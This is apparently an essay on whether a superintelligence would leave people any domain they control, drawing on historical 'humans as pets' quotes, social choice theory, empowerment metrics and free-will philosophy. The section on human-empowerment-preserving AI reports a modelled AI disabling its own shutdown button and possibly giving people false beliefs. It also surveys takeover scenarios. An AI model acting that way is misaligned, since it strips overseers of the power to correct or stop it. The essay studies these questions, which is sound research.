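# Would a superintelligence leave humans any domain it does not control?

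## The question and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that far exceeds humanity at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, though several companies say they are trying. Much of the debate concerns whether people would survive it. If they did, a further question is whether it would leave them any domain it does not control.

In an imaginary town of a few thousand people, farmers decide what to plant, but an AI controls the rainfall. Merchants trade at prices the AI sets. The town elects a council and counts the votes honestly, but the AI chooses the news that voters see during the campaign. Chemists at the town's research institute make real discoveries, but no workshop within reach will build anything beyond limits the AI has fixed. Nobody gives these people orders, and some of them are proud of their work. Yet they can't change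 the rainfall, the prices, the news or the limits through any vote, purchase or experiment.

A domain here is a set of matters that people might settle for themselves, such as how to run a town or what to study. In a town under a superintelligence, people could still decide some things, such as whether to plant wheat or barley and whom to elect as mayor. But they would live in a managed environment, one where an agent sets and maintains the conditions and the residents cannot overrule it. A prison comes close, except that a court can overrule the warden. Whether the town's elections still count as its own domain depends on whether "control" means intervening, being able to intervene, setting the conditions of choice, or shaping what people want.

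Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field. A machine could meet that definition by beating each person at each task and still lose to eight billion people with their armies, factories and courts. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, note that some experts reserve the word for an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The stronger sense is the relevant one here because the claim concerns control over everything people do, including what they do together.

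Alignment means making an AI's aims fit those of the people it should serve. It would help, but it does not answer the question, since an AI might run the town's weather and news out of care for the townspeople. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that many of the risks would remain even if researchers solved alignment. He writes that the future would belong to a superhuman AI whether it treated people well or badly.

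### Three different outcomes

People who warn that humanity may "lose control" to AI can mean quite different outcomes. One is that everyone dies. Another is that people survive but hold very little of the world's resources, because machines own or use nearly all the land, energy and computing power. A third is that people live, rich or poor, under conditions that an AI sets.

Writers on the subject often merge these outcomes. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps and group extinction with "permanent disempowerment" as the forecast of one camp. Disempowerment is the sudden or gradual loss of people's ability to affect what happens to them, so the term covers both the poor survivors and the managed ones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an online exchange about a similar ambiguity. The forecaster Eli Lifland had written that humanity might "no longer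 be in control" of its future within 3 to 12 months, and another poster asked what people meant by that. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" agreed that the phrase was confusing, because some people use it as a euphemism for total extinction and others use it for something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

It matters which outcome a writer means, because an argument for one may not support another. Suppose the people of a remote valley own a millionth of the world's wealth, and nobody can reverse what they decide about the valley. They are poor by the standards of their age, but they have kept a domain. The managed town, by contrast, could be richer than any town that exists today. Someone who predicts extinction has to show that an AI would have a reason to kill people, or would kill them while pursuing something else. Someone who predicts a tiny human share of resources has to say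 who would own what, and whether they would keep it. The claim about managed environments depends on whether the people inside can overrule the agent that sets their conditions, which cannot be inferred from their survival or wealth.

### Domestic animals and pets

The idea of people living on under machine rule is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to humans as animals are shaped by natural selection. He argued that people were building their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better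 off than in his wild state.

Butler also argued that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, much as people depend on livestock. He acknowledged that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, a prospect he thought very remote. He did not recommend the arrangement, and ended his letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

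Butler reused the passage in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) but changed its attitude. He now attributes the expectation of comfortable domestication to "many", and the writer who reports this view calls such a future dishonourable. In the letter it was "reasonable to suppose" that machines would be kind, but in the novel there is only "reason to hope" so, and the machines will rule with a rod of iron. The novel also explains why people would not simply stop using machines. The population has grown in reliance on steam, so suddenly withdrawing it would cause general collapse, as if the population had doubled with no more food.

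The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea from Butler. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes two of his radio broadcasts from 1951. In one, Turing considered keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that people should feel greatly humbled even if that worked. In the other, he reasoned that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and would soon outstrip human powers. He concluded that people should expect them to take control in the way Butler's novel describes. He joked that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Gonçalves reads the broadcasts as satire on intellectuals who protect their own standing, though he thinks Turing did believe such machines were possible. On that reading, Turing's prediction of machine control deserves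 less weight as a forecast than it seems to when later writers quote it alone.

The best-known version has a doubtful source. In November 1970 Life magazine ran Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, on what might happen if a computer in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defences put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. According to the quotation, people might never get control back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

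Minsky disputed the article, and Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations the article attributed to him. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey, and calls Turing "Ronald". But the specific denial on record concerns a different line, a prediction of human-level machines in three to eight years. Muehlhauser does not report Minsky specifically denying the pets remark, and he lists the rebuttal's whereabouts as an open question. The remark is therefore best described as attributed to Minsky. Most later writers omit this qualification, including Sparrow, who bases an argument about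 freedom on the remark.

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, welcomed the prospect. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reports him telling a technology conference in Austin that robots would one day treat people much as people treat dogs, and that this would "turn out really good for humans". He thought this was hundreds of years away. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reports him saying that he had started feeding his own dog filet steak, on the principle of doing unto others. Wozniak had earlier feared that robots would end the human race, but he was reassured by the thought that very intelligent machines would know they have to preserve nature, including humans, and would realise they need us. The second reason is Butler's. The first would still apply once machines could build and repair themselves, but conservationists protect species and habitats, and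 will cull individual animals to do so.

All four men more or less assumed that machines would be in control, and they differed mainly over how people would fare under them. The animal comparison also leaves out how much more people do. An owner who feeds and shelters a dog has met most of its needs, but in the managed town, people farm, trade, campaign for office and do chemistry. Controlling them would mean controlling what those activities can achieve, which is a larger job than keeping a dog.

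### The argument in five premises

The claim that a superintelligence would leave humans no domain of their own can be set out as an argument with five premises.

1. A superintelligence will exist.
2. It could observe and alter the conditions of any human activity.
3. It would have reason to keep humans alive.
4. It would control what they do, on purpose or as a by-product of something else it was doing.
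5. It could keep people occupied under that control, and they would not resist effectively.

The conclusion is that every human activity would go on by its permission.

"Permission" can be read weakly or strongly, and the weak reading needs only some of the listed premises. If people are alive and an AI could alter the conditions of anything they do, then whatever they do continues because the AI lets it, even if the AI never interferes. On the strong reading, the AI actually arranges human life and the arrangement lasts. The premises about control and occupation support this reading. Someone could accept that people would depend on a superintelligence's restraint and still doubt that it would choose to manage a town.

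The phrase about by-products makes the premise on control easier to satisfy than it looks. An AI might regulate rivers to keep electricity steady for its data centres, and so limit what people could plant or build on the banks, without having any goal related to farming. But the word "any" makes the premise about capacity very demanding, because a single activity whose conditions the AI could not control would be an exception. That activity might be a conversation in a kitchen or a proof that someone works out in their head. Such an exception might offer little comfort, since people could keep control of their private conversations but lose control of their town.

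Doubts about the five premises also compound. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a probability of about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). This is a reason to examine the premises one at a time and to be careful with the word "would" in the conclusion.

The camps that Amadori and colleagues describe disagree with the argument at different steps. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" grant a superintelligence all the power the argument needs, but many of them deny that it would keep people alive. In their scheme, a managed human population could only be a form of permanent disempowerment. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else and will be able to keep the AI under control. A government or a company would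 then set the town's conditions, using the AI as its instrument. The townspeople might not notice much difference, but someone could still overrule the AI. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over some or most human work without overturning the economic and political order, and people continue to take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Anyone who holds this view will reject the premise about capacity, and perhaps the one about existence. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between the camps.

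Forecasts bear most directly on whether a superintelligence will exist, and they shifted sharply in November 2026. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Largely because of that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Superintelligence is a higher bar, since it means far exceeding humanity, but the update cites a simple model by Tom Davidson that puts it only about a year after November 2026 if improvements in software alone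 can sustain the acceleration. The group's dates have changed a lot. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group's December 2025 update put superintelligence in 2034. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers. Mowshowitz puts the chance of researcher-replacing AI in 2027 somewhat below one half, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks some people are overreacting when they treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and that anyone who gives it no significant chance is making a clear mistake.

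## What it means to control a domain of activity

A gardener decides each spring whether to grow beans or roses on a plot. An AI owns a robot that could dig up and replant the plot overnight but has sat unused for ten years. The AI also runs the only seed shop in the district, which sells only beans and roses. The AI has never tried to influence what the gardener likes. Whether it controls the garden depends on which of the four senses of "control" we mean.

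### One garden, four answers

In the narrowest sense, control means intervening to change what someone does or what comes of it. The robot has never left its shed, so the AI does not control the garden in this sense. Control can also mean standing power, the ability to intervene at will, whether or not anyone uses it. The AI has had that every night of the ten years. Control of conditions means fixing the options, rules, resources and information within which others choose. The AI has this too. The gardener has never grown tomatoes because nobody will sell her the seed. Control of preferences means shaping what others want so that they choose as the controller wishes. The AI has left her tastes alone, so it does not control the garden in this sense either.

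Small changes to the story could change one of these answers without changing the others. If someone scrapped the robot, the AI could no longer dig up her roses, but it would still decide what she could plant. If a rival seed shop opened, she could grow tomatoes, but the robot could still dig them up. If the AI had spent the ten years showing her films of rose gardens, picked because they make people want roses, it might have filled the plot with roses without the robot or the shop. If she came to love roses because a neighbour did, the neighbour influenced her preferences but did not control them, unless the neighbour was steering her towards a choice.

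The senses also overlap, though not always. An AI that can change the shop's stock tomorrow has standing power over the garden and also controls its conditions. A developer who paved half the valley and then died also fixed the gardener's conditions, but no longer has power over anyone.

Standing power can extend to people's preferences. In *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, an online discussion from 2022, one commenter imagines an AI that could manipulate people but does not want to. Another describes an AI that cares slightly about everything. If it were a tiny bit better for someone to sip their water at 10:04:22 than at 10:04:25, this AI would arrange what that person sensed so that they sipped at 10:04:22. The second commenter thought this was literally infeasible even for a superintelligence, but expected that anything close to it would drastically reduce human control.

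### Decisiveness and the replant action

Social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how individual choices combine into collective results, has an exact test for standing power. A person is decisive over a matter if, for each possible result, they have an action that produces it whatever anyone else does.

The economist Amartya Sen brought the idea of a protected personal sphere into this theory. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives the example of someone who wants pink walls. Other things being equal, society should let them have pink walls even if most people would prefer white. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) states the condition formally. It concerns two complete descriptions of society, x and y, that differ only in something private to one person. If that person prefers x to y, then whenever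 x is available, society must not choose y. If they prefer y to x, then whenever y is available, society must not choose x. To have a right in Sen's sense, a person must have this say over at least one such pair.

Sen's condition requires that a person's preference prevail, but someone else may do the acting. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, recalls one of Sen's cases, in which doctors follow the known wishes of an unconscious patient. Sen thought this served the patient's liberty. A robot that planted beans because the gardener wanted beans would also meet his condition. The definition of decisiveness above is stricter because it requires the gardener to have an action of her own that settles the matter.

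Economists record such abilities in an effectivity function, which lists the sets of outcomes that each person or group can force. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) defines a group as effective for a set of outcomes if its members have strategies that keep the outcome in that set whatever everyone else does. In the paper's example, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one and dress at the same time. Each is decisive over their own shirt, because they can make sure it is white or make sure it is blue, but neither can make sure that the two shirts match.

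The garden can be described with the same kind of table. The gardener chooses a row, the AI chooses a column, and each cell shows what grows.

| | AI leaves the plot alone | AI replants with beans | AI replants with roses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardener plants beans | beans | beans | roses |
| Gardener plants roses | roses | beans | roses |

If the AI could only leave the plot alone, the table would have a single column and the gardener would be decisive. With all three columns, neither row gives the same crop throughout, so she can force only what was already certain, that the plot will hold either beans or roses. The AI is decisive because each of its replanting columns gives one crop whatever she does. This is true however rarely the AI replants, even if it never does.

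If the robot could plant only beans, the last column would disappear. The gardener and the AI could then each guarantee beans but not roses, so neither would be decisive over the plot. An AI can therefore end someone's domain without taking it over.

Effectivity functions cover groups as well as individuals, which matters because people settle many things together. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) describes a voter as decisive when neither side has a majority without her vote, so that she can bring about either Yes or No. Hardly anyone is decisive alone in an ordinary election, but the voters together can still produce either result. A superintelligence would therefore leave humans a domain if there were some matter on which all people, acting together, could force either of two different results, whatever the AI did.

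### Guaranteed and permitted domains

The answer depends on which of the AI's actions go into the table. Peleg includes only legal moves and says that his model does not cover coups d'état. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, likewise point out that models of this type assume people follow the rules and do not analyze enforcement. If the law forbids the AI to touch the plot, the table of legal moves has one column and the gardener is decisive. But if the AI could break that law and nobody could stop it, the table of everything it can do still has three columns.

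A guaranteed domain is one where people are decisive even when everything the AI is able to do is taken into account. A permitted domain is one where they get their way only because the AI leaves some of its actions unused. The gardener has a permitted domain, though she might spend her whole life in it without noticing any difference from a guaranteed one.

Some measures of freedom do not distinguish an AI that chooses not to interfere from the absence of an AI. Basteck and Lojkine measure a person's freedom by her menu, the set of results she could bring about by changing her own stated preferences while everyone else's stayed the same. If an AI that could control a gardener's plot prefers to leave it alone, the gardener's menu contains both beans and roses, as it would if the AI did not exist. The menu does distinguish freedom from welfare. Basteck and Lojkine mention that a benevolent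 master's slave may live well without having any power.

Pettit argues that getting one's way by favour falls short of freedom. Like Sen, he holds that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like prison, so freedom can't consist just in getting what one wants. A free person would also have got the alternative if they had wanted it. Pettit adds that this must not depend on the goodwill of someone more powerful. Otherwise a person could become free by learning to flatter a hostile master, which seems as wrong as becoming free by learning to like prison. The same thought underlies his theory of domination, on which being subject to an uncontrolled power of interference makes a person unfree even if nobody uses it.

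Someone could reject Pettit's view of freedom and still need the distinction between guaranteed and permitted domains, because a permission can end for reasons that have nothing to do with the gardener, such as the AI finding another use for the land. But a permitted domain can be at least as secure as a guaranteed one. Suppose engineers gave the AI a lasting aversion to touching other people's gardens. The gardener's domain would still be permitted, since the AI would be able to replant the plot, but the aversion might outlast any court. A plot that was safe only because the robot could not cross a river would count as guaranteed, but only until someone built a bridge. Pettit allows that independence from others' favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for them to impose their will.

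Guaranteeing everyone a protected sphere can also conflict with respecting unanimous preferences, as Sen's theorem shows. In his example, a prude, a neighbour or nobody may read the only copy of a book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let it corrupt the neighbour. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy it even more if the prude had to. The prude's sphere rules out the prude reading it, since the prude prefers that nobody does. The neighbour's sphere rules out nobody reading it, since the neighbour would rather read it. Both would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so respecting unanimous preferences rules out the neighbour reading it too, and no option is left. An AI that promised everyone a protected sphere, and also promised never to choose a result when everyone preferred another available one, could not always keep both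 promises.

### How much a person can affect

Decisiveness gives a yes or a no for each matter. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, gives an amount. It is the greatest quantity of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into a later state of the world. As Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explain, the original version concerns the state in which a sequence of n actions ends:

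empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the state after the last one, and I is mutual information, or how much someone learns about A by seeing S. The maximum is over all the ways a person might choose their actions, so what they actually do doesn't affect it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the measure as covering what an agent can change but doesn't have to.

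When chance plays no part, actions fully determine the end state. They carry the most information when every reachable end state is equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts empowerment at zero bits if actions change nothing and log₂ N bits for perfect control over N states. A gardener who can choose between beans and roses, with no robot present, has one bit of empowerment.

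A grid of square cells shows how the measure behaves in an enclosure. At each step, a walker can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. Four steps allow 625 sequences of moves, but many end in the same place, so on an open grid the walker can reach only 41 cells (5.36 bits). In general, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells there in n steps. Inside a 3-by-3 room, it can reach at most nine cells (3.17 bits), however many steps it takes.

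| Steps | Open grid | 9-by-9 room, from the centre | 3-by-3 room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 41 cells, 5.36 bits | 41 cells, 5.36 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 5 | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 57 cells, 5.83 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 8 | 145 cells, 7.18 bits | 81 cells, 6.34 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 20 | 841 cells, 9.72 bits | 81 cells, 6.34 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

The small room limits the walker at once. The larger room has no effect on a walker who starts at the centre and takes four steps, because the wall is just out of reach. From five steps on, the walker can reach fewer cells than would be possible without walls, and the difference keeps growing because the room has only 81 cells. A measure with a short horizon can therefore miss an enclosure. Someone who measured only what people could change within a week might find no loss of power in a town whose limits take ten years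 to reach.

How much a limit restricts someone also depends on their position. A walker in a corner of the 9-by-9 room can reach only 15 cells in four steps (3.91 bits), so the walls restrict them immediately. In the managed town, the chemists whose discoveries no workshop will build are close to the limit on what they can do, while a farmer who wants to grow the same wheat as last year may never come near it.

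### AI that tries to preserve human power

Some researchers want to make measures like these the goal of an AI system. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment in the 2005 sense has no clear link to whether people can attain goals. Their alternative covers a wide range of goals that a person might have, without guessing which ones the person actually has. For each goal, they take the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with some discount for delay. They then raise each result to a power ζ greater than 1, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm.

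Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. The exponent ζ gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably. If ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, and we ignore delay, two certain goals give one bit, but four goals with a 50% chance each give zero bits because each adds only a quarter to the sum.

The formula for combining different people's scores strongly protects those with the least power, and a parameter ξ sets how strongly. If ξ is 3, the AI could not justify taking someone's last bit of choice by raising the power of seven other people who had one bit each, however large their gains.

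Heitzig and Potham then work out what an AI with this objective would do in simple mathematical models. It would avoid giving people too many options, because people who make mistakes choose badly when they have very many. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. In a model where a person errs 10 percent of the time and delay does them little harm, the AI would ask once before obeying. It would usually let people pause it, but in most versions of the model it would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help.

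A working button would let people overrule the AI on whether it should exist at all, and could turn some permitted domains into guaranteed ones. Here, an AI whose only aim is human power disables the button to serve that aim. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such an AI might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make cooperation harder, and that it might gain more power than it gives them.

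These results are theoretical. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), drew on a learning experiment in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares that is far simpler than a real town. It called for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment is always at least as large as goal revelation, their term for how much someone watching events could learn about which goal a person was pursuing. Goal revelation is in turn at least as large as a lower bound calculated from a version of Heitzig and Potham's individual power. A high score on this version of individual power therefore guarantees a minimum level of the other two measures, but a high score on either of those doesn't guarantee high individual power.

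An AI that maximised empowerment could prefer to give people broad influence over things that serve none of their goals. If the gardener could set ten lamps on her fence to any of 1,024 patterns, she would gain ten bits of empowerment, while choosing between beans and roses gives her only one. Goal revelation can be high even when people never get what they want. If a planting machine were rewired to produce roses when asked for beans and vice versa, a gardener who kept asking for what she wanted would reveal her goal perfectly but never achieve it. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three scores were correlated but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three is by itself a safe objective for an AI.

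Another weakness of these formulas is that they calculate a person's power given the AI's policy, meaning the rule by which it acts. If the policy is to leave the plot alone, the gardener has her full bit, just as she would with no robot in the district, so the score does not distinguish domains the AI permits her to control from those she is guaranteed. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even minimising human power. This would help because the AI would then have a reason to leave people with abilities that do not depend on its good behaviour.

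The score also depends on what people can observe. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, defines it by what reaches the agent's own sensors. If an AI controlled those sensors, it could give the gardener a high score by using a convincing screen to show her whatever garden she asked for.

### Nature, states and markets

An objector may say that if people lose a domain whenever something else controls the conditions they act under, then they never had any domains for a superintelligence to take. Nobody has ever chosen all the conditions of their own life. Weather limits what farmers can grow, governments zone land and tax incomes, and most sellers have to accept the market price.

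The objection also arises if we add a column to the table for a hailstorm that destroys the whole crop. The gardener can then no longer guarantee beans or roses, even if there is no AI. If people had to be decisive against the weather, they would be decisive over very little. The definition avoids this by counting only what other agents do, but there should be some reason for treating agents differently from the weather.

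One reason is that an agent can respond to what the gardener does. Hail doesn't depend on what she plants, and if she learns how often it falls and covers the beds, the weather won't change in response. In Peleg's example, two people each choose a shirt. When they dress at the same time, neither can force the shirts to match. If one dresses after seeing what the other has put on, that person can make the shirts match or clash every day, even though both still choose their own. An AI that watches the gardener before acting is in the same position as the person who dresses second, and it could respond to any plan she made to get round it.

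Markets are different because usually no single agent sets the result. Peleg describes young Israelis choosing a profession. Each one's income will depend on what their rivals do and on other things outside their control, and Peleg sees this as part of the freedom of a market. This description no longer applies when someone produces the result on purpose. Pattanaik and Xu consider a government that deliberately chooses policies it knows will cause unemployment. They would be inclined to count a jobless person's lack of income as a constraint that the government imposed. That person may be just as poor as someone who lost a job in an unplanned slump, but the government could have chosen otherwise and can still change the policy.

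The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related distinction, which McQuillin and Sugden discuss. A monopolist who sets one price for everybody leaves customers to adapt as best they can. A manager in a mining town with no other work can use the threat of dismissal to control the rest of a worker's life. McQuillin and Sugden imagine a mine owner who hires only people who attend her church. They compare rules under which a worker bargains away his choice of worship when he takes the job with rules under which he keeps that choice whatever he signs. Both sets of rules have the same effectivity function, so a list of what each party can force does not distinguish them.

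An AI that sold water only to gardeners who grew roses would exploit the same gap. A gardener would still be decisive over what she planted, since nobody would stop her from planting beans, but the beans might die without water. A test for decisiveness over planting would miss the AI's control over the water, so control of conditions has to count as a separate sense of control.

States come closest to the managed town, because a government deliberately sets conditions, watches how people respond and revises its rules. But a government consists of people, and it needs other people to collect its taxes, fight its wars and carry out its orders. If enough of them refuse together, they can often force it to change its policies, even without elections or courts. A dictatorship that needed nothing from its subjects would not face that limit, and its country would be a managed environment whether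 or not it used AI. A superintelligence therefore differs from an ordinary government partly in degree.

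## Whether a life arranged by a stronger agent is still one's own

People who can't determine how things turn out may still make plans, do the work and deserve the credit. A gardener whose beans survive only because an AI leaves them alone still planted them. Autonomy means directing one's life by one's own aims and judgements, and philosophers disagree about how much of a person's life someone else can arrange before that person is no longer autonomous.

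### A gift of $250

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) illustrates the problem with a friendly AI whose goal is for a certain worker to have at least $1,000,000. The AI can model her mind and surroundings well enough to predict that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. She then earns the amount it predicted.

On one reading, the worker did nearly everything, since she made 99.975 percent of the money and the AI added 0.025 percent. On the other, her effort made no difference to the total, because if she had planned to do no work, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the full million.

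A defender of the first reading can answer that the AI handed the worker $250 and left, so if she had stopped working then, she would have had $250. Yudkowsky replies with Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, a predictor that is almost never wrong has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. People who take one box treat their choice and the prediction as linked, although the money is already in place. By the same reasoning, if the worker were someone who would decide to be idle, the AI would have set aside a million dollars for her.

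The choice between the readings therefore depends partly on how accurate the forecast is. If the AI could misjudge her, she might take the $250, quit and end up poor, and her effort would matter after all. A more accurate forecast makes this less likely.

Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does and leaves any further earnings to her. She ends up with $1,999,750. The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much money, but he argues it constrains her less because every dollar she earns adds to her total. The table shows what she would end up with under five policies, assuming the AI's forecasts are correct.

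| Policy | She earns nothing | She earns $500,000 | She earns $999,750 | She earns $1,200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | $0 | $500,000 | $999,750 | $1,200,000 |
| $250 whatever she does | $250 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,250 |
| Top-up to at least $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $1,000,000 whatever she does | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 | $2,200,000 |
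| Whatever brings her to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

If she earns $999,750, the fixed gift of $250 and the top-up both leave her with $1,000,000, and she couldn't tell from her bank statement which policy the AI was following. They differ only in what would have happened if she had worked less. The same is true of the flat million and the exact target, which both leave her with $1,999,750.

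The top-up is also less restrictive than the second reading implies. It sets a floor of $1,000,000, so a worker able to earn $1,200,000 would still gain from the last $200,000 she earned. But someone who could never earn more than $999,750 would spend her whole working life below the floor, where nothing she did could change her total.

Yudkowsky worries that this makes the worker's preferences oddly demanding, since she would accept a gift from an AI that reasoned one way and resent the same gift from an AI that reasoned another way. He accepts this result, arguing that people sometimes care how they reach a goal as well as whether they reach it. A commenter on the essay offered a simpler account, in which she need only care what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. She would then judge the AI by a whole row of the table and ignore how it reasons.

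Another reader pointed out that a lot still depends on her under the top-up. If she works, the top-up gives her very little and she earns a fortune herself, whereas if she doesn't, it gives her the fortune and she stays idle. She can't control how rich she will be, but she does decide whether to spend those years building a business, and some people would care more about that.

### A world with better rules

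Yudkowsky argues that help from a much stronger agent can do harm in two ways. It can cut the link between what people choose and what they get, as the top-up does. It can also be so dependable that people stop trying, as some children do when they have a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. He rejects the idea of an AI hiding its help, even though this might prevent the second harm, because people can want to actually steer their lives, and a convincing illusion would not satisfy that want.

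His remedy is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. The rules would have to be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. He takes the idea from courts that follow precedent, which let people sign a contract knowing how a judge will treat it. He also takes it from gravity. Because everybody knows that gravity doesn't adapt to individuals, engineers learn how it works and design around it instead of praying for it to spare an aeroplane. He offers this as a minimum that any better proposal should match.

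A reader objected that rules worth having might not be simple. Gravity acts on mass, but a rule against accidental death, for example, would have to distinguish an accident from a risk someone chose to take. Such rules might need so much judgement to apply that they amounted to a mind, and people would then live under an alien intelligence posing as a law of nature. The reader thought it might be better for that mind to seem like a person, since people have plenty of practice at predicting one another.

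Yudkowsky answered that predictability is what counts. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but people can predict a judge by thinking along similar lines. He added that people could understand the rules without understanding the process that produced them. This leaves open how much good the AI could do with rules that people understand. Human law gives little reason for optimism, since Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can know all the regulations now in force. He suggested a constitutional limit that would keep the entire law short enough for one person to read in a month. When a reader claimed that a fair tax code would take about a page, another replied that a single popular American tax credit takes several pages.

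A different objection concerns who chooses the rules. One reader wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up". The economist Robin Hanson had already raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), which describes a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it. Hanson replied that this would still put everyone under the control of something its designer loved, and that many people would see it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

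The AI's disappearance does more to answer Hanson than the rules do. An AI that stays to maintain the rules, and that nobody can overrule, still runs a managed environment even if it rarely acts, because it keeps its power to intervene and its control of conditions. If it really disappeared, nobody would be maintaining those conditions, and people could change whatever they had the means to change.

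Even then, the AI might have chosen the rules to get particular results. With good enough forecasts, choosing a town's electoral system could amount to choosing its next ten mayors. The rules would look like the flat million, where results vary with what people do, but the AI would have picked them for their outcome, as it did with the exact target. Philosophers of free will have studied such cases for decades, mostly with human or divine planners.

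### The intervener who never acts

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagines a man called Black who wants another man, Jones, to do a certain thing. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against it, Black would use a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide and act as Black wished. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

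Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds him just as responsible as he would have been without Black. He therefore rejects the popular principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done something else. He argues that we excuse someone who acted under a threat because the threat led them to act, whereas Black's readiness to step in had no influence on what Jones did.

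The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) retells an ordinary case about a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. The learner, Sally, steers to the right. If she had tried to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car right. It still seems natural to credit Sally with the turn.

The most influential reply concerns how Black knows in time what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might twitch whenever he is about to choose one of the two options. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet argued that any such sign creates a dilemma. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something earlier has fixed his decision, and people who think that determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still change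 his mind after Black has decided not to intervene, so he could have done otherwise.

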